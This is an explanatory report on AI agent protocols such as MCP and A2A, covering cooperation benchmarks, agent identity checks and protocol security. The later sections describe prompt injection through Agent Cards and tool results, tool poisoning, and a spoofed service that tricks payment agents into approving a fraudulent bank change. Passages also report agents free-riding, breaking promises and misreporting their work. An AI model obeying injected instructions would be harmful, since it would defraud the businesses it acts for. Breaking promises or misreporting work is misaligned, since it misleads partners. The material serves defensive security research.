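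ProtocolBench tested software versions that are now out of date. It used release 0.3.3 of A2A's Python toolkit, and the protocol reached version 1.0.1 in May 2026, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026), which measures the overhead of first contact in MCP, A2A and ACP, uses release 1.1.2 and a version 1.0 Agent Card. ACP has also merged into A2A, which removes one of the four options for most new projects.

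It's also unclear how closely the benchmark followed A2A. A sample A2A request in the appendix has no `method` field or JSON-RPC version, and it goes to a path that A2A doesn't define. An agent that follows the specification should reject it. If the experiments sent requests in this form, the results reported for A2A are for a custom format rather than A2A itself.

All the agents came from one research team and ran on one machine. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a protocol helps agents built by different developers, or how well it works over a slow or unreliable network.

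None of the later studies repeats the four-way comparison. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) compares MCP, A2A and a mixture of the two, but these setups differ in more than the protocol. With MCP, one agent calls its tools from a single context, while with A2A it delegates work to other agents.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) comes closest to testing MCP against direct calls. It compares MCP with command-line tools on one software task, using five models and seven harnesses. The number of tool definitions sent with each request varied sixfold between harnesses that used the same protocol. Agents also often used a different interface from the one the researchers gave them, so the paper recommends checking which interface an agent used before attributing the result to a protocol.

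## How well do agents from different developers work together?

The supplier's agent and the haulier's agent come from different companies, unlike the agents in ProtocolBench. They can exchange valid A2A messages about the 200 chairs and still fail because each assumes the other has booked the lorry, or because both have booked one. The haulier's agent may promise a Tuesday slot and then give it to another customer. The supplier's agent may give the wrong number of pallets without either agent noticing. To work together, the two have to agree on the state of the job, divide the work, catch mistakes and keep their promises. A protocol can carry messages about all of this, but it can't make an agent send them or act on them.

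Researchers call cooperation with a partner one hasn't trained with ad hoc teamwork. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves are often bad at it, because the copies settle on habits that no other program shares. In one kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs trained this way averaged 194 points with their usual partners and −30 with partners from a separate run of the same training method (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*).

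Agents from different developers can differ in their model, harness or owner, and each difference needs its own test. Models may interpret the same sentence differently, and harnesses may pass a new message to the model at different times. The agents' owners may also want different things and keep information from each other.

### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of different models. It gave two agents text maps of the same 6 × 6 maze, each with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had up to 50 turns to find a route, and both had to agree on every move. They wrote in ordinary language, without MCP, A2A or any set format, and another model extracted the agreed route from the transcript.

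The score is the share of the route that the agents covered. If the shortest route has 8 steps and they stop 2 steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

The team tested 32 models. As a control, it gave both half-maps to a single agent, so that the agent had the same information as a pair. About a third of the models did worse with two half-maps than with one complete map. Almost all did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves than when they had both half-maps alone, so the conversation itself caused part of the drop in performance.

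In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 used coordinates differently:

```text
                     Agent 1's map    Agent 2's map
row 1, column 2      path             hidden
row 2, column 1      hidden           wall
```

Agent 1 wrote (1,2) for row 1, column 2. Agent 2 read the column first, so it looked at row 2, column 1 and found a wall. Agent 1 had also wrongly reported both cells as paths. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent had an early sign of the mismatch. The confusion over the chairs' delivery date was the same kind of failure.

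When two different models worked together, their score depended on which one went first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 started, it defined its coordinates and symbols before proposing a move, but when it went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker agents, while bringing o3 in later helped less. A company that can't afford a strong model for a whole negotiation might use one for just the first message.

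Pairs of agents from different developers had mixed results. GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1 than those models did with their own copies, but the difference was within the margin of error. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models.

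Davidson and colleagues argue that agents need to be good at improvised conversation, because nobody can write a protocol for every situation or force other companies to use one. That is a fair point in general, but a one-line agreement about coordinates would have prevented the Grok failure.

### Sending a probability instead of an answer

The maze was still hard for some newer models in October 2026. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) found in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of mazes when it had the whole map, but almost none when two agents using the model each had half the map and sent each other their full replies. This comparison is less fair than the earlier one because the single agent had a complete map instead of two halves.

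The team looked for a better kind of message. An agent that sends only its preferred answer hides how close the decision was. Suppose two agents must answer yes or no, and each has evidence that the other can't see. The first agent's evidence makes "yes" 70% likely. The second agent's evidence lowers that to 55%. The first agent has one more piece of evidence, but what it implies depends on what the second agent saw:

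| What they send | First agent | Second agent | First agent again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilities | 70% | 55% | 45%, so no |

If the agents exchange only answers, the first agent can't tell whether the second agent's evidence lowered the probability to 55% or raised it to 85%, because the second agent would reply "yes" either way. The first agent therefore can't interpret its own last piece of evidence. In the mathematical model behind this example, such agents end up with the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

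Language models gained little from this at first, because the probabilities they reported were unreliable. A small program that corrected the probabilities, trained on 100 other mazes, at least doubled the success rate after four rounds. Much of the benefit for GPT-5.4 nano came from the layout of the mazes, which ran from top left to bottom right, so the correct move was right or down 97% of the time. A rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well for that model as the trained program. With GPT-5, the trained program did slightly better than the rule, which is weak evidence that agents can use each other's uncertainty once the probabilities are reliable.

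### Two programmers, one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more practical job. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two new features to an open-source library. Two agents each build one feature in separate copies of the code. The features are compatible, but they usually affect the same lines. The test software merges the agents' changes and checks both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both.

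| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6% | 5% |

The pairs did worse even though each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair up to twice as many as a single agent. Both agents in a pair had the same model and harness, so differences between developers can't explain the result. The agents sent each other free text through an MCP tool called `openhands_comm_send`, and MCP delivered the messages but didn't define their content.

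The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't raise the success rate, which for GPT-5 was 27.9% with or without them. When the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs of agents had conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

The researchers read 50 failed attempts and looked for the cause of each. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Only 26% were failures to communicate, such as an unanswered question. A better message format might help with the last group, but probably not much with the other two.

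### A failed exchange, step by step

One of these failures involves `groupby`, a function in the Jinja2 library that sorts items into groups, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option, off by default so that "CA" and "ca" go in the same group. Agent 2 had to add a `reverse` option, which reverses the order of the groups.

1. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230. It mentioned that `case_sensitive` should default to `False`.
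2. Agent 2 agreed to wait until Agent 1 had finished.
3. Agent 1 added its option correctly and told Agent 2 to insert `reverse` immediately after it.
4. Agent 2's copy of the code had no `case_sensitive` option. To avoid a conflict when the copies were merged, Agent 2 added that option as well as its own.
5. Agent 2 reported the new function with the wrong default:

```python
case_sensitive=True
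```

6. Agent 1 didn't correct it, and the task failed.

The collaboration failed because the plan required Agent 2 to wait for a line that would never appear in its copy of the code. Agent 2 therefore had to recreate its partner's work and got a detail wrong, and Agent 1 missed its chance to catch the error. The messages had arrived, and `True` and `False` are hard to misunderstand. The agents also shared an incentive, since neither could succeed unless the merged code passed both sets of tests.

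Khatua and colleagues blame the failure on the agents discussing where to edit but not which values to use, and suggest that one message about the default would have prevented it. But they also report that Agent 1 had already stated the correct default. Sending Agent 2 the exact line of code to copy would have been safer. Agents that use A2A could fail the same way, because they can't see each other's files either. They could avoid this by sending the code as an artifact.

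### When does a team beat a single agent?

The benchmark's developers repeated the test in May 2026 with GPT-5.5. CooperBench (2026) reports these results:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Two equal agents with a shared Git repository | 51% |
| One agent | 56% |
| A lead agent and a helper, with a shared task list and scratchpad | 61% |

Two equal agents now lost only about five points. The newer model may partly explain the smaller loss, but so may the shared repository, which let the agents see each other's code. The repository also led to a new kind of failure in 32% of the pairs, where both agents copied from each other until their code was identical, which could leave out one of the features.

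The lead agent did better because it had to combine both features into one working version. This team passed 31 of 50 sampled tasks. It passed only 15 of 46 without the shared scratchpad and 20 of 48 without the shared task list. Switching off its MCP option mattered far less, as the team still passed 30 of 50.

Claude Opus 4.6, another recent model, still did much worse when two agents worked together without such structure. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its results on 47 of the tasks. One agent passed 26, and two equal agents passed 13. Two agents whose software enforced agreed rules, for example on review and testing, passed 28, which is too close to 26 to show that they did better than one agent. Du, Zhang and colleagues also judged 183 of the benchmark's tasks to be broken, so the absolute scores are uncertain, but comparisons on the same tasks are more reliable.

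Taking turns can also help. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports that on 14 closely linked tasks, GPT-5.5 agents working in parallel passed 2, while a single agent passed 5. Agents working one after the other also passed 5, and they passed 8 when the first agent left behind a test that the second had to keep passing. On 14 other tasks, where the second agent never broke the first one's work, adding the test lowered the result from 9 to 8. These samples are tiny, but the test helped only on the tasks where the failure it is meant to prevent occurred.

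An earlier benchmark, *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), compared teams of agents connected as a star, a chain, a tree or a graph, in which agents can talk to each other directly. The paper calls these structures coordination protocols, although A2A could carry the messages in any of them. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the graph worked best for research tasks and that adding agents sometimes lowered performance. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are now old, and the benchmark compared models and team structures, not agents from separate companies.

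Teams can also win simply by spending more. Du and colleagues' Relic study recorded the cost of ten larger software projects, each attempted three times with each of three models:

| Arrangement | Groups of requirements completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents that review each other's work | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| Eight agents, with software choosing routine actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
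| The same, with enforced rules | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The first team of eight completed about twice as much as the single agent but used 13 times as many tokens. The study didn't test the single agent with 45 million tokens. The third row is a fairer comparison because that team used only 26% more tokens than the single agent, and it completed 71% more. But that team also had software that chose its routine actions, and the single agent didn't, so the gain may not come from having eight agents.

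### Partners with interests of their own

In the maze and coding tests, both agents have the same goal, but buyers and sellers have different ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for competing businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The agents search, negotiate and pay through a web protocol that the Microsoft-led team designed for the market, not through A2A or MCP. The market accepts agents with different models and harnesses, but the researchers ran both sides, so the agents' owners are simulated.

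The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search function returned ideal results. They did much worse as the market grew. All the models favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer.

Suppose a purchasing agent needs 200 chairs. One supplier offers them at €95 each within two seconds, and another offers them at €85 each a minute later. If the agent accepts the first offer without waiting for others, its company overpays by €2,000, even though every message is valid and both sides understand the price. Accepting the first offer also gives suppliers a reason to compete on speed instead of price.

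Other tests put agents in mixed-motive situations, where they gain from cooperating but can also gain at each other's expense. A common example is a public goods game, in which each player can pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone, including players who pay nothing. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites one study in which reasoning models became free-riders in such games and another in which models built for stronger reasoning cooperated less. A more capable purchasing agent may therefore cooperate less with a supplier, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

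In the Concordia contest, agents entered by many teams dealt with unfamiliar partners in simulated social situations described in ordinary language, from bargaining to collective action. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents had particular trouble when they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm. The agents interacted inside the organisers' simulation and used neither A2A nor MCP.

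### Current models with unfamiliar partners

Chirra and colleagues published the most encouraging recent result on 30 November 2026. They gave coding agents the rules of a cooperative game and up to two hours to write a program that could play it with an unknown partner. OpenAI's models worked in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, so the partners came from different models and harnesses. The finished programs then played 1,024 games per pairing without further help from a model.

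In every tested version of Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai, pairs of programs written by different models beat the best earlier result for programs trained separately by the same method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair. Scores still depended on the partner. In one Overcooked kitchen, programs by Claude Opus 5 averaged 209 points with copies of themselves but 120 with programs the same model wrote in a separate session.

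The team also tested the value of a written convention. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Human players have published conventions for what the hints mean, and an existing program called the Will-Hanabi bot follows them. These are the average scores with that bot as the partner:

| Model that wrote the program | Without the conventions | With the conventions |
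|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.4 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 | 20.3 |

The bot scores 21.1 when paired with a copy of itself, and the two strongest models came close to that score as its partners just by reading the document. The conventions play the same role as Agora's protocol documents.

Cooperation in these games is easier than in business in some ways. Both players have the same complete rules and the same goal, and the programs exchange no free-form messages that a partner could misread. The models may also have learned similar ideas about the games from similar training data.

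Some of the early failures persist when agents have to share information on their own initiative. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store but didn't tell them to use it. GPT-6 Astra used it to coordinate in all 50 test worlds, but Google's Pro-tier model never did. Success depended mainly on whether the agents wrote anything in the store, and also on whether they looked again after their partner had written something. Cheaper models weren't always worse, since GPT-5 nano coordinated in 45 of 49 worlds. Results for a single model can also be unstable. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 26 of 49 worlds in the original experiment and 7 of 28 in the replication.

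Larger teams still do worse on average, but the drop is now small for the strongest models. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for agents with simulated bodies, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, while the success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable. Smaller models also take many actions that don't help. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four smaller models on long group tasks. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the tasks, and less than a third of its actions contributed to success.

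### Which differences have researchers tested?

| Test | Different models | Different harnesses | Separate owners | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (Davidson and colleagues) | In some pairs | No | No | Free text |
| Coding (Khatua and colleagues) | No | No | No | Free text through an MCP tool |
| Market (Bansal and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Simulated | Its own web protocol |
| Games (Chirra and colleagues) | In some pairs | In some pairs | No | None during play |

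None of these tests used A2A or involved two companies each running their own agent. Agentified assessment uses A2A, but it scores one agent at a time.

Results could be worse when agents have separate owners. The coding agents had instructions to share their plans early and name the exact lines they would edit, and the agents that wrote the game-playing programs had been told that the programs would face unfamiliar players. A haulier's agent may have no such instructions, and the supplier can't add them. But companies can stop using a partner whose agent keeps getting orders wrong, an option the experiments don't allow.

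## How can an agent check who another agent is and whether its claims are true?

In the tests of cooperation, researchers chose the agents and ran both sides. A purchasing agent that finds an unfamiliar supplier has to decide whether to deal with it before sending an order or any private data. That decision involves three questions:

- Who published the Agent Card?
- Who is at the other end of the connection now?
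- Are the skills listed in the card real?

An agent's identity and its claims can each be false independently of the other. A fraudster might copy a real supplier's card and change only the address. Someone might use a stolen token to order chairs in the buyer's name. Or a correctly identified supplier might advertise a skill that its agent doesn't have.

### What signatures, OAuth and mutual TLS prove

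A card's signature doesn't identify the person or company that holds the key. A fraudster could sign a false card with a new key and point to that key in the header, and the signature would be mathematically correct. The purchasing agent therefore needs a source other than the card to tell it which keys belong to the supplier. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists other choices that the standard leaves to the client, such as which signing algorithms to allow and what to do when a supplier revokes a key. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that agents can choose whether to sign, and an unsigned card has no signature to check.

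The supplier also has to protect its key. AG2's *card signing*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, advises developers to keep the key, where they can, out of the program that serves the card. Otherwise, an attacker who took over that program might be able to change the card and sign it again.

When the purchasing agent connects to `agents.supplier.example`, the server's TLS certificate shows that its operator controls that domain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that clients check the certificate. But a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a similar domain, so the check helps only if the buyer knows the supplier's real domain.

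The supplier also needs to know who is calling. With OAuth, the purchasing agent sends a token that an authorisation server issued for the buyer's account, so the supplier can apply that customer's prices and credit limit. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary bearer token can use it. Mutual TLS requires both sides to present certificates and prove they hold the matching private keys, so a copied certificate is useless on its own.

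| Check | Who published the card? | Who is connected now? | Are the skills real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card signature | The holder of the signing key | Not shown | Not shown |
| Server's TLS certificate | Only which domain served it | A server for that domain | Not shown |
| OAuth token | Not shown | A caller with a token for the buyer's account | Not shown |
| Mutual TLS | Only which domain served it | Holders of both private keys | Not shown |

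Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTERSAGE* that these checks don't identify what matters about an agent, such as its developer, its code and the organisation that runs it. Their main point holds, because every certificate and token would still work if the supplier replaced the model behind its agent. Their further claim that OAuth assumes a human user is too strong, because an A2A card can offer a form of OAuth in which a program gets a token for itself.

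### Why a correctly signed card can still mislead

Suppose the supplier signs a card that promises delivery of any number of chairs within 48 hours. The signature proves that the supplier made the promise, but not that the supplier has ever delivered that fast.

A card can also mislead without a false statement, because the client usually puts its text into a model's context. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten kinds of manipulation in three groups. Some bias the choice of agent, for instance with unsupported accuracy figures or instructions addressed to the model. Others misrepresent skills, such as by listing several that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. The rest use techniques such as look-alike characters or large amounts of irrelevant text to hide the problem from automated checks. A supplier, or anyone who has taken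 over its signing key, can put all ten into a card with a valid signature.

### 310 cards from 36.1 million domains

To see what real agent cards contain, researchers requested one from each of 36.1 million registered domains found in a March 2026 web crawl. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. They probably missed many cards on subdomains such as `agents.supplier.example`.

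A card counted as "valid" if it had all eight fields that A2A 1.0 requires. The software discarded every other reply, presumably including cards in the older 0.3 format, and the paper doesn't include a count of the discarded cards. All 310 cards therefore pass this basic check by definition, so the census can't show what share of published cards conform. It also doesn't include a count of signed cards, so it's still unclear how many suppliers use the optional signature.

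Two people labelled each card independently and then settled their disagreements:

| Label | Cards |
|---|---|
| Benign | 282 |
| Suspicious | 27 |
| Malicious | 1 |

The two labelers initially agreed on 300 of 310 cards, or 96.8%. Because most cards are benign, two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 84%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.804, which is still high. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious.

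The card of one cryptocurrency analysis agent included marketing text claiming that the agent should be the top recommendation for a whole category of questions. A person would read this as advertising, but a model choosing an agent could treat it as an instruction.

The labels describe only the text of the cards, because nobody tested the agents behind them. A politely written card from a company that falsely claimed to sell oak chairs would probably count as benign. The census is good evidence that openly manipulative cards were rare in early 2026, but it provides little evidence about how many suppliers exaggerate.

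### Using a model to screen cards

The same team built SECCARD, a tool that checks a card before the card can influence the client's choice. It first checks the required fields, then uses fixed rules to look for signs such as invisible characters, private network addresses and superlatives. Finally, a separate language model judges the text. The model has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can't make it act.

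The team tested nine judge models on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards, with the 28 suspicious or malicious ones as targets. For the second set, the team took 60 benign cards from the census and made ten manipulated versions of each. The third set contained 260 manipulated cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, recall is the share of bad cards that the judge caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cards it wrongly flagged. These are five of the nine judges:

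| Judge | Real cards: recall | Real cards: false positives | Altered cards: recall | Altered cards: false positives | Synthetic cards: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
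| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The best-known result, 97.0% recall with 1.7% false positives, slightly overstates the judge's accuracy. The 1.7% is one card out of 60. In the full census of real cards, the same judge, GPT-5.5, flagged 39 cards, 14 of which were harmless. The census had 282 benign cards, so the false positive rate was about 5%. At that rate, a purchasing agent comparing 20 honest suppliers would exclude one of them on average.

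The synthetic set includes no benign cards, so a judge that called every card malicious would score 100% on it. Scores still varied widely by judge, from 25.8% to 92.3%. Mistral Nemo caught 27 of the 28 real targets but only about a quarter of the synthetic ones, so a judge that does well on one set may do poorly on another.

SECCARD also sends the judge at most 6 kilobytes of each card. More than 95% of the real cards fit within that limit, but for longer cards, a client should ignore any text that wasn't sent to the judge. The team didn't measure whether the manipulated cards would have changed a client's choice, and it left the study of attackers who adapt to the tool to future work.

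A judge that reads only the card can catch a skill that contradicts the rest of the text, such as a weather agent that offers to move money. It can't tell whether a plausible claim is true, such as an agent's claim that it provides quotes for office furniture, because the card would read the same either way.

### Eleven gaps in the A2A specification

The client is responsible for screening. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) instead looked for weaknesses in the protocol itself. They assumed that every party follows all of A2A's requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing, so any attack that is still possible comes from a gap in the specification.

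The method has three stages:

1. Language models turn the specification into 929 short formal statements, and software checks each one against the original text.
2. The 283 statements that describe states, or moves between them, become a single model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. It covers the whole exchange, from finding an agent to the end of a task.
3. A language model searches this model for ways to break a security goal. A further round of checks rejects any attack that an existing rule prevents, and people review the rest.

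The result was eleven weaknesses:

| Stage | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Unattested skills, unclear trust in signing keys |
| Starting a task | Conversation contexts without an owner |
| Doing the work | Updates that continue after access ends, unprotected pieces of artifacts, conflicts between simultaneous requests, unverified webhook addresses |
| Waiting for input or approval | Overly broad authorisation, identity lost along a delegation chain, agents that wait for each other in a circle, no time limit |

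**Contexts without an owner.** The chair quote belonged to the context `ctx-12`, which groups related tasks so that the supplier's agent can use what it learned earlier. A2A defines no owner for a context. If a competitor with its own account at the supplier learned the context's ID, it could start a new task in it. The supplier's agent might then reveal the buyer's plans to the competitor, and the competitor's messages could affect the buyer's later quotes. Lotfi and colleagues propose tying each context to the client that created it and letting only that client share it.

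This finding is open to dispute. The specification requires an authorisation check on every request and applies its access rules to "tasks and other resources". Lotfi and colleagues read these requirements as covering only tasks, but a careful developer could read them as covering contexts too. An explicit rule about ownership would settle this. The attacker also needs the ID, which is hard to obtain if the supplier uses long random ones.

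Each agent in a delegation chain can authenticate only its direct caller. For example, a buyer's purchasing agent may delegate to a supplier's agent, which delegates to a haulier's agent. When the haulier's agent sends a request for approval back up the chain, A2A has no field for who first made the request or how many agents it passed through. The buyer's employee sees a request from the purchasing agent and can't tell whether the haulier, the supplier or someone else wants the approval.

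By default, credentials bypass the chain of agents, which limits the damage. But if the agents have agreed to pass credentials along the chain, a dishonest agent in the middle could keep one and reuse it. Tying the credential to the agent that requested it would prevent this, but Lotfi and colleagues object that nothing in the protocol identifies that agent. They propose a signed record of the original requester and each step of the chain, along with credentials that work only for a named recipient. The team at Eon had encountered a simpler version of this problem in production.

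The supplier writes every field in an A2A skill, and the protocol has no way to verify the contents. A dishonest agent can advertise furniture quotes, receive the buyer's confidential requirements and return an invented price, using only valid messages. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that an outside body could sign a statement about a particular skill, and that clients should require one before delegating sensitive work.

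They also built formal models of these three weaknesses. In each model, software found a sequence of steps that broke the security goal, and adding the proposed fix removed that sequence. This supports their reading of the rules, but they didn't attack any running agents. Suppliers may already have closed some of the gaps in their own software.

The automated part of the search made some mistakes. It accepted 16 candidate weaknesses, and the human reviewers found that one was a duplicate and four were already prevented by existing rules. The other 11 out of 15 give a precision of 73.3%. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, so outsiders might have rejected more. The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines precision with recall:

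```text
precision = 11 / 15 = 0.733
recall    = 11 / 11 = 1
F1        = 2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) = 0.846
```

The reported 84.6% therefore assumes that the search missed nothing. This can be true only for the search's own list of candidates, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the specification has. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, given only the specification, proposed nine attacks, and all nine failed the same checks.

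Lotfi and colleagues reported the problems with contexts and delegation chains to A2A's maintainers. The project's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification. The paper doesn't say which changes the committee supports.

### Who would vouch for the supplier?

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to give the buyer more than the supplier's word. Each of them requires the buyer to trust someone else:

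| Remedy | What it can prove | Whom the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The registry accepted the card | Whoever vets the entries |
| Selective-disclosure card | The registry signed the fields shown, and the agent holds the matching key | The registry that issued the card |
| Platform attestation | The card came from a program running under an approved account | The operator of the supplier's platform |
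| Skill attestation | An outside body vouched for a skill | That body and its tests |
| Reputation score | A monitor rated the agent's past behaviour | The monitor and its data |

A registry could check a company's legal name and bank details, or accept any agent card that anyone uploads. A2A doesn't define what a listing means, and as Ghumare notes, it leaves the choice of catalogue to the developer. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes a small index that points to a separate file of signed facts about each agent. Outside auditors could sign some of those facts, and the design is meant to let an issuer revoke a credential in under a second. Fast revocation would help if an auditor discovered that a supplier's fire safety certificate for its chairs was false. But the buyer still has to decide which auditors are competent.

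**Selective disclosure.** A public card shows every skill to every visitor, including competitors. Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, propose a card whose fields the agent can reveal separately. For each hidden field, the registry adds a random value, called a salt, and computes a fingerprint:

```text
fingerprint = SHA-256(encode([salt, "skills", list of skills]))
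```

The registry signs a card that contains only the fingerprints of the hidden fields. To show its skills to a buyer, the supplier's agent sends its list of skills and the salt. The buyer recomputes the fingerprint from these and compares it with the signed one. If the fingerprint were made without a salt, a competitor could guess likely lists of skills and check each guess against it.

The agent also signs a short message that names the buyer, the time and the exact card it is presenting. The buyer rejects the message if it is more than five minutes old. Someone who has only copied the card can't sign this message, so the check also helps show who is connected now.

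The draft requires every card to show a stable identifier for the agent, so two buyers who compared cards could see that they had dealt with the same one. This contradicts the draft's claim that companies can't link separate presentations of the same agent. Such linking matters little for a furniture supplier, which wants customers to recognise it. A more serious gap is that the draft relies on the registry to verify the agent's identity and its right to claim its skills, but leaves the details of registries out of scope. The draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026, and its sample card uses a version of A2A from before 1.0.

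An **attestation** is a signed statement by one party about another. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a system in which the platform that runs an agent vouches for it. When the supplier's quoting program starts, an identity service called SPIRE gives it a certificate that names the account it runs under. The program signs its card with the matching key, and other software on the platform checks that this account may serve that card. Another program on the platform can't impersonate the quoting agent, even with a perfect copy of the card.

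This system works best inside one company, where the same people run the platform and the agents that rely on it. An outside buyer would have to trust the supplier's identity service. The system can also pass a card that an attacker altered before the program started, because the program is genuine. To prevent this, Red Hat is exploring a second signature, added when developers build the software. Companies can run the system in an audit mode, where it records a mismatch but continues to trust the card.

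Neither signature covers the quality of the quotes. Zou and colleagues propose that each skill's distributor issue a separate credential for it, tied to one agent so that another can't reuse it. If the supplier licensed its quoting software from a specialist, the buyer could confirm the license, but the software could still use an out-of-date price list. The paper describes a design and leaves performance measurements for later work.

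The outside body that Lotfi and colleagues suggest could go further by giving the supplier's agent 50 sample orders and checking its quotes. The result would describe the agent as it was on the day of the test. If its model or prompt later changed, the signature on the old statement would still be valid until the statement expired, so statements about agents that change often should expire quickly.

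A reputation score based on past behaviour can include things that a test before the sale can't, such as late deliveries. AgentLair (2026), which offers agent monitoring, shows a sample card with a trust score of 78, a confidence of 0.85 and the trend "improving". The score has no signature of its own, so a supplier could write 95 in its own card and sign that. A buyer should therefore get the score from the monitor or insist on the monitor's signature.

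Even a genuine score is hard to use. A new supplier has no history, and a dishonest supplier could build a good record on small orders, then cheat on a large one. It could also abandon a bad record by starting again under a new name, unless the score is tied to something expensive to replace, such as a registered company. The buyer also needs to know what the monitor observed, because a record of fast and polite replies is poor evidence of how well a supplier delivers chairs.

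For a purchase like this one, the buyer can also collect its own evidence. It could ask for a quote without revealing anything confidential, then order five chairs and check them before ordering the other 195. Unlike a signature, the trial order directly tests whether the supplier can deliver, but it takes longer and doesn't show that the supplier can handle the full order.

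## How far does a malicious message spread through connected agents?

A supplier with a verified identity can still send harmful text, perhaps without knowing it. Suppose someone adds an instruction for AI models to a product note in the supplier's stock database. The stock server returns the note in a valid MCP result. The supplier's agent copies the note into its quote, which it sends to the buyer's purchasing agent as a valid A2A artifact. If the purchasing agent's model obeys the instruction, the attack has crossed two protocols and a company boundary without violating either standard.

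This works because a model reads everything in its context as text. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, describe what the model receives at step *t* as:

```text
c_t = (h, p, S_t, R_≤t)
```

Here *h* is the host's fixed instructions, *p* is the user's task, *S* is the set of tool schemas and *R* is the tool results so far. MCP delivers these parts in separate fields, but the model chooses its next action based on all of them together, so it has to infer that *h* contains instructions and *R* contains only data.

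Tool descriptions are especially vulnerable because the host usually loads the descriptions from all its servers into the model's context before the job begins. A description from one server can therefore change how the agent uses another server's tool. This attack is called tool poisoning, and it can work even if the agent never runs the poisoned tool.

### A changed bank account

An agent that receives a malicious message may ignore it, check it or act on it. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) followed attacks through whole tasks to see which of these happened.

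In one task, a company's agents review a vendor's request to change its bank account. A coordinator has to find the service that holds the vendor's records. A payment agent then accepts the new account only if the records include both a confirmation call and an authorisation, and the true records include neither.

In the harmless version, the coordinator asks the records service and the payment agent keeps the old account. In the attacked version, another service rewrites its public profile to look like the records service. The coordinator chooses this service, which falsely replies that the change is confirmed and authorised. The payment agent then applies its rule correctly and marks the new account as ready.

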